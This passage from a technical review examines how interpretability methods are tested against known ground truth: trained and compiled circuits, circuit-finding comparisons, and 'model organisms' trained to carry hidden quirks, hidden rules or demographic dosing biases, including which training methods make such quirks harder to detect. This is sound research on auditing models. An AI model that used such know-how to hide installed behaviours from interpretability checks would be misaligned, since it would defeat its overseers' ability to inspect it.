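Gupta and colleagues compared the weights and behaviour of these models with those of transformers trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. To compare weights, they measured the difference between weight histograms for the frac_prevs task using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. To compare behaviour, they used ACDC, which finds circuits by testing connections one at a time. They replaced the components that ACDC rejected with their average activations, measured the remaining accuracy at several strictness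 thresholds, and correlated the results with those for ordinary transformers.

| Network | Difference in weight histogram from ordinary training | Correlation with ordinary training under ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained with IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Networks trained with SIIT are clearly closer to ordinary ones than compiled networks are. Those trained with plain IIT were slightly closer still, but Gupta and colleagues consider that difference too small to support a claim. The histogram is a weak test because shuffling a network's weights would destroy the algorithm but leave the histogram unchanged. The correlation is more relevant to testing circuit-finding methods, but it is an average over only five tasks.

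### Comparing circuit-finding methods

Because the circuits are known, Gupta and colleagues could score five methods on whether they found the right connections:

- ACDC works backwards from the output and drops each connection whose removal has little effect.
- Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. A second version does this for connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.
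- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradients over several points between two runs.

The score was the AUC for distinguishing connections in the circuit from those outside it. The effect size in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score for the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
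|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components, whereas an earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, did not show which was better. Connection-level probing differs significantly from ACDC, even though its effect size is smaller than EAP-IG's. This can happen if the test compared the methods task by task, because the effect size does not account for which scores belong to the same task.

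Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC on 16 tasks. That result is compatible with a modest difference in either direction, so their conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks is too strong.

The training procedure may also have made some methods less accurate. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until both accuracies reached 100%. If swapping one connection moves a network's score for the right answer from 10 to −10, the log loss rises from almost 0 to about 10. EAP multiplies the gradient at the starting point, about 0.000045, by the change of 20, and estimates a rise of 0.0009. EAP-IG also samples gradients between the two endpoints, where the loss is steeper, so with enough points its estimate would be close to 10.

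The estimates can shrink by different amounts for different connections and inputs, which can change the ranking. The poor results for EAP and subnetwork probing may therefore partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well, so small gradients are not a problem for every gradient-based method.

Known circuits also let researchers count the spurious connections a method adds separately from the real ones it misses, which a score based only on the network's output cannot do. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares a new method, CircuitLasso, with EAP-IG on 16 InterpBench tasks. The two methods got the same number of connections wrong on 11 tasks and differed by at most one on the others. But CircuitLasso added fewer spurious connections on average (0.44 against 0.54 per task) and missed more real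 ones (1.90 against 1.65).

### How far the circuit is really known

Training used swaps, so Gupta and colleagues checked the 16 main models with other replacements. Replacing a single component outside the circuit with its average activation had almost no effect. Replacing it with zeros affected the output in eight models. In six of them, zeroing the most influential outside component changed at most about 11% of outputs. In frac_prevs, it changed 43%. In a related task, which subtracts the share of closing tokens so far from the share of opening ones, zeroing the median outside component changed 75%.

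These results may be consistent with the intended circuit. If an outside component always adds 0.3 to the output, swapping its activation between inputs changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes the 0.3. The strictness loss allows such constant contributions. Gupta and colleagues accept that the zero-replacement results may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider this method unreliable.

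Replacing all the outside components with their averages at once gave results that are harder to explain. Accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On frac_prevs, where the correct answers lie between 0 and 1, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 29% stayed within 0.1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that so many replacements push the activations outside their usual range. But replacing a constant contribution with its average would change nothing, so the outside components probably vary with the input in ways that replacing them one at a time did not reveal.

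Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, got better results from ten of the models added later. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other inputs, the answers still matched those of the intact network between 97.3% and 100% of the time. It isn't clear whether the improvement came from the version of training used, which swaps several outside components together, or from the test's replacement method, which was closer to the swaps used in training.

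A circuit can agree closely with the network without being the one the network was trained to carry out. On a sequence-reversal task, the known circuit agreed with the network 97.8% of the time, while circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG averaged 100%. Méloux and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in tiny XOR networks.

The known circuits also specify components more precisely than connections. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only a circuit's listed connections could leave out contributions that its components normally make. They had to keep every outgoing connection of each component to reproduce the intended behaviour. Scoring a method on the connections it lists could therefore penalise it for including one that the circuit needs.

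SIIT also does not determine what happens inside a component. It trains whole attention heads, so a head could carry a variable in which positions it attends to, in the information it copies, or in both. A researcher knows which head was trained to compute "the share of x so far", but not which direction in its activations represents that share. Gupta and colleagues did not use the collection to test SAEs, partly because each model has so few features, and they suggest training at the level of directions as a next step.

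Even with these gaps, the circuits are useful for testing the scores researchers rely on when the circuit is unknown. Geng and colleagues replaced parts of each known circuit with other connections. They scored the original and altered versions by how closely their output probabilities matched the intact network's, then checked on new inputs which version reproduced more of the network's answers. On a task that returns the last element of a sequence, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 5% of comparisons when they replaced the rest of the network with activations from other inputs, and in 77% when they replaced it with zeros.

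### Annotations and new cases from 2026

Researchers can know where a circuit is without knowing what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, added explanations for 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits. They traced each component back to its variable in the original program, described its role in words, and gave it one of five tags. In frac_prevs, for example, the MLP that marks each "x" is tagged "indicator" and the head that averages the marks is tagged "aggregator".

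They then gave language-model agents the circuits without the explanations and let them run experiments. The best agent chose the right tag for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common tag. Another agent identified the overall task in 83% of cases. The agents' written descriptions were less reliable, with a best average score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents are unlikely to have read the answers for these circuits in published work, which is a risk with famous circuits such as the one for name completion.

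The circuits are mostly very small, averaging fewer than two components. There are also far fewer distinct circuits than models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* excludes one of the 84 program-based models as defective and another 48 because their circuits duplicate those of 8 models it keeps. Many of the programs differ only in the function they apply to each number, such as a sine or a cube, so they have the same circuit.

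Its attempt to add new cases also shows that SIIT does not work reliably. Only 8 of 30 candidates were usable. Of the rest, 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. InterpBench had already used 59 TracrBench programs, so the remaining ones may have been harder. A collection of successfully trained networks will tend to leave out algorithms that are difficult to train this way.

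The same paper reran the five circuit-finding methods on 16 held-out cases. EAP-IG had the highest median AUC when the calculation used circuits of ten fixed sizes, but ACDC overtook it when the calculation used every available threshold. The ranking therefore depends on how the AUC is calculated. A method can also score well and still choose many wrong connections, because the median circuit contains only 5.7% of the possible connections. The paper's own method had a median AUC of 0.946, but when it was limited to the number of connections in the true circuit, only about half of those it chose were right.

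### Causal role and component training

Component-trained networks and IIT networks both learn from the values of the intermediate features. Component training rewards a network for making a feature predictable from its activations, while IIT rewards it for using those activations as the algorithm uses the feature.

Geiger and colleagues compared the two on images of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the label. If it is 0 to 3, the label is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. They aligned each digit with the corresponding quarter of an early layer. In the component-trained network, they trained linear classifiers to identify each digit from its quarter, and this training also adjusted the network. The test images included digits in positions where they never appeared during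 training, such as a 1 in the top right.

| Training | Label accuracy, training | Label accuracy, test | Interchange accuracy, training | Interchange accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 99.1% | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Component-trained | 99.6% | 0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| IIT | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| IIT, swaps only within the same quarter | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Label only, with quarters of images swapped | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |

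Training on the digits themselves barely changed the interchange accuracy. This is direct evidence that making features available in the right place doesn't ensure the network uses them from there as intended.

The large difference on test images arose because the full version of IIT also moved activations between quarters, so the network could learn from a top-right 1 without seeing one in an image. Without those moves, IIT failed the test too. Swapping quarters of the images worked almost as well, probably because each quarter of an early convolutional layer depends mainly on the pixels in the same quarter of the image. The fairer comparison is on the training images, where IIT reached 99% and component training 89%.

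In one language task, BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The aligned variable was the relation between the sentences' verb phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". Swapping phrases between training sentences produced perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy. IIT, which changes activations instead of inputs, produced nearly perfect results on both, provided that the aligned activations were in layer 6 or later. A researcher can therefore choose a reasonable algorithm and still get a poor reference by assigning its variables to the wrong place in the network.

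IIT's advantage also varied between tests in a third task, where a network followed instructions in a grid. Its interchange accuracy was similar to component training's on new combinations involving colour (71% against 68%), but higher on new combinations involving size (65% against 46%). Combining the two methods gave the best interchange accuracy on the digit images and on all four grid tests. A researcher who needs a component-trained reference can therefore add the interchange loss during training, and the strictness loss if other parts of the network must not contribute to the computation.

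## Whether results on constructed cases hold for ordinarily trained networks

Researchers test interpretability methods on constructed cases because they want to use them on ordinarily trained networks. They usually justify these tests by arguing that a method that fails when the answer is known should not be trusted when it is not.

### What passing and failing imply

Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar", not a full validation. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that can't find accurate circuits in its small transformers won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. The term is misleading because a worst case is normally the hardest one, so a method that passes it should also work on easier ones. Gupta and colleagues mean an easy case, where only failure is informative.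 They also acknowledge that results on their models may not represent results on larger ones.

Success on an easy constructed case is weak evidence that a method works on ordinarily trained networks, because the method may depend on whatever makes the case easy. For example, a method that examines residual stream entries one at a time could find every variable in a Tracr network, but might find nothing in a network that spreads each variable over hundreds of entries.

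A method's failure on a constructed case is strong evidence against it only if the case is no harder for that method than an ordinary network would be. A small network with a simple task may still be harder. Lindner and colleagues concede that some methods might rely on properties that real networks have and compiled ones lack. Two results described earlier may come from unfair tests. Edge attribution patching did badly on InterpBench models, which have unusually small gradients, and SAEs did badly on planted activations with about half the dimensions needed to read off the active features.

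The table uses made-up pass rates to show how much this matters. It assumes that, before the test, the method has a 50% chance of working on ordinary networks.

| Constructed case | Pass rate if the method works on ordinary networks | Pass rate if it doesn't | Chance it works, after a pass | Chance it works, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An easier version of an ordinary network | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
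| Odd in a way that affects the method | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In both cases, passing the test only slightly raises the chance that a method works on ordinarily trained networks. Failing nearly rules the method out in the first case but is only weak evidence against it in the second, so a researcher needs to know why a method failed before dismissing it.

### The same behaviour installed in different ways

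A model organism is a language model that researchers train to show a particular behaviour, often to test whether interpretability methods reveal it. The behaviour is the ground truth. Nobody knows how the network stores it, so researchers can check whether a method reveals the behaviour but not whether it found the right components.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied how much the results depend on the way the behaviour is installed. They trained 61 model organisms from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when discussing food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts.

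Six of the seven training methods started from a finished model. They used demonstrations of the quirk, documents that incorporated the quirk, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Each of these three types had one version with an equal amount of unrelated data and one without. The seventh method, integrated DPO, repeated a stage of OLMo's original training after changing some of the data to fit the quirk.

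Organisms that show a quirk more often might be easier to interpret for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until nearly every version of a quirk appeared at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. They also trained 96 "students" on the outputs of other organisms or of models instructed to show the quirk. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher.

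They tested four interpretability methods. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations, here the average difference between the organism's activations and the original model's, to see whether the quirk appears in the resulting text. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens convert activations into scores for words. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which a language model that hadn't been told the quirk identified it from an activation oracle's answers.

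| Organisms | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, average over all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of directly trained organisms, average | 16.3% |
| Students of organisms trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of organisms trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Activation oracles appear moderately successful when tested only on directly trained organisms, but nearly useless when tested only on students of DPO organisms. The difference in how often the organisms showed their quirks is too small to explain this gap. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained organisms may be easier to interpret partly because their training data is stylistically unnatural, whereas students learn from their teachers' ordinary-sounding responses.

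Models trained with integrated DPO were consistently among the hardest to interpret with oracles and steering, though not always with the logit lens. The ranking of the other training methods depended on the quirk, the base model and the interpretability method. Adding unrelated data, which is meant to make quirks harder to find, clearly lowered accuracy in only two of eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo organisms. It clearly raised accuracy in two and made little difference in four. Regenerating the training data for the submarine quirk also changed the results. Shuffling the data hardly changed them, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to detect anyway.

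This is strong evidence against drawing general conclusions from organisms trained in only one way. It doesn't show which training method gives the right answer for naturally occurring behaviours. Integrated DPO has a more plausible training history, but it changes only one stage of training, and the study had no naturally occurring quirk for comparison. An organism can also be hard to interpret without being realistic. The models were small and the quirks harmless, so the figures may not hold for something like deception in a large model.

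These tests are easier than most real cases because they include the original model, which lacks the quirk. The methods generally did best when they compared the organism's activations with those of the original, and someone studying an ordinary model often has no such model for comparison.

### Side effects of installing a behaviour

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined how installing a behaviour affects the rest of the network. They compared each organism with its original model on general knowledge, conversation quality and the style of its written reasoning. They also checked whether the differences in activations revealed the purpose of the training.

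The study began with 80 published model organisms that follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The organisms kept only 86% of the original model's conversation quality. They also scored 47% on the naturalness of their reasoning, where 100% means that a language model acting as judge couldn't tell it from the original's. Some organisms trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no explanation even when asked for one. A method that relies on explanations would fail on these organisms, but that failure would be weak evidence of how it would perform on an ordinary model.

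Wang and colleagues retrained the organisms on the same rules with DPO, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens became more useful for recovering the rule in the organisms whose knowledge and conversation quality improved most. They also reanalysed 19 of the OLMo organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' study. Again, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in organisms with better general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Part of that correlation may reflect differences between the three quirks.

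Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often hid the quirk, whereas Wang and colleagues found that organisms closer to the original model were easier to read. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the first is clearest for oracles and steering, and the second concerns the logit lens. "Realistic" can also mean either that an organism has a plausible training history or that it keeps most of its abilities, and an organism can have one of these properties without the other.

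A further experiment makes a general rule look unlikely. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to show demographic biases in medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The Jacobian lens revealed more of this dosing bias in models with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). In models trained to favour diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, it revealed less of the bias when conversation quality was better (−0.40).

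Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show that damage causes methods to succeed or fail. Still, the direct measurements of damage are a good reason to report more than how often an organism shows its behaviour.

### A language model with readable neurons

Model organisms have known behaviours but unknown internals, while compiled networks have known internals but don't process natural language. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a compromise between the two.

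Their five-layer model learned to predict text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but the model keeps only the eight strongest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. This encourages neurons to specialise, but the model needs more of them. An ordinary transformer reached a similar loss with MLP layers one-eighth as wide.

Only some of the claims about this model rest on its construction.

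| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| At most eight neurons in an MLP layer are active for a given token | Built into the architecture |
| The layer's output is a weighted sum of those neurons' output vectors | Built into the architecture |
| A certain neuron responds to loud noises | Inferred from the texts that activate it most |
| A certain group of neurons produces a certain prediction | Inferred by removing neurons |
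| A certain attention head has a certain role | Not known, as in an ordinary transformer |

To test whether neurons have clear meanings, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen neurons, then use the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate them. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary transformer with a similar loss and 50% for guessing. The activating texts were chosen in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so the score tests weak activations less thoroughly. A neuron that responds strongly to loud noises and weakly to several unrelated things could still score well.

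The circuits are also less certain than the architecture. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. When Korznikov and colleagues kept only 11 neurons and zeroed the rest, "eat" retained 95% of that probability. When they instead removed those 11, it still retained 20%, so other neurons can partly produce the same prediction. Of 15 further prompts, 14 yielded a circuit of at most 50 neurons that passed the same 95% test. These circuits are small, but different ones might also pass, as with other trained networks.

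The strongest use of the model relies only on what the architecture guarantees. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs, which reconstruct an MLP layer's output from itself, with transcoders, which predict that output from the layer's input. Because they could read the layer's 8,192 output vectors directly from the weights, they could check how closely each method recovered them. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and its nearest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, compared with about 0.24 expected for random directions.

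The transcoder also did better when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active latents or how they were chosen, so its advantage doesn't depend on matching the layer's exact design. But a transcoder is always a wide, sparse layer, and so is the layer it was imitating. In an ordinary transformer, the MLP neurons are not sparse in this way and may not correspond to the features a researcher wants. The comparison is good evidence that reconstructing a layer's output can lead to the wrong directions, but weaker evidence that transcoders find the right ones in ordinary networks.

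Korznikov and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron was mainly associated with about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings. One combined body parts, time expressions and two other patterns. Compression can therefore produce neurons with mixed meanings. But the dense layer was trained only to imitate the sparse one, never to predict text, so neurons in ordinarily trained networks may arise differently.

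### How extraction and comparison affect circuit claims

Comparing circuits is one way to show that a constructed network resembles an ordinary one, but the result can depend heavily on seemingly minor choices in how the circuits are extracted and compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied this with transformers trained to predict the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They generated the proofs from fixed rules and randomised the names, so they knew which rules each proof required, but not how a network applied them.

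One study compared a dense transformer with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each, it listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. The number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one was 0.67, so the two networks seem to use many of the same heads.

Most of that overlap came from tied scores. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores were unchanged.

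As a simplified example, suppose the same 100 heads tie for first place in both networks. Taking the ten lowest-numbered heads from each gives identical lists, with an overlap of 1. Taking ten at random from each gives lists that share one head on average, for an overlap of about 0.05.

Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.16, about the same as a random baseline. Two extractions from the same network had an overlap of about 0.8 at 75% sparsity, but random selections of the same size overlapped nearly as much, so even comparisons within one network need a baseline.

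Other conclusions were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared three starting points for a further round of training. The ranking of the starting points by circuit size did not change when they extracted the circuits again or represented attention differently. But this ranking can stay the same even if the circuits contain different components.

Because Sheng and Fu knew the rules, they could also run a causal test. In the sparse network, they removed components that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. This supports the claim that the components help to combine rules, at least in some tasks, even if other circuits are also correct.

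Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the type of circuit, the extraction rule and its threshold, how ties were broken, the random baseline and the level at which circuits were compared. Readers could then see how much a claimed match depends on these choices.

### Checks that make transfer more credible

Testing a method on several constructions helps if they have different weaknesses. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using model organisms trained in many ways, including students of other organisms, and matching how often they show the behaviour. A method is also unlikely to give misleading results for the same reason on a compiled network and on one trained to carry out the same program. Ten networks from one compiler would share its peculiarities, so passing on all ten could be little more evidence than passing on one.

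It also helps to vary the difficulty gradually. If a method fails on only one test, nobody can tell whether it was close to succeeding. With planted activations, a researcher can increase the number of active features until recovery fails, then ask which side of that point a real network is likely to be on. With model organisms, Wang and colleagues moved the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

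new weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · organism's weights.

One organism with a bias about patients' age showed the biased behaviour as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too rarely to be useful at q = 0.6 and below. As q fell, the organism regained most of its lost medical accuracy. Researchers can therefore compare organisms with the same bias but different amounts of damage to check whether a method's success depends on the damage.

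Constructed networks should match ordinary ones in the properties a method uses. These include gradient size for edge attribution patching and the constant offset in the activations for SAEs. Matching a few statistics can still leave important differences. Wang and colleagues warn that people could optimise model organisms for the chosen scores without making them more realistic.

The most direct check is to compare how methods rank on a constructed benchmark with how they rank on ordinary networks. Three methods would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, and five only one time in 120, so the comparison needs more than a few methods. The larger problem is that ranking methods on ordinary networks requires a score, and there is no known answer to base it on. Researchers can first check a score on constructed cases, as Chanin did for SAEs, and then apply it to ordinary models.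 Agreement between the two rankings is more convincing if the score measures something other than what the methods were designed to optimise.

Measurements from outside the network can sometimes help. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used experiments that alter genes to test whether attention in models trained on cell data reveals which genes affect one another. In one cell line, attention did about as well as simple correlation when the experiments suppressed genes and worse when they activated genes. In another line, attention did better. These experiments test claims about cells, not about how the network computes its output. The results also show that there may be no single ranking for a constructed benchmark to match, even with the same methods and type of model.
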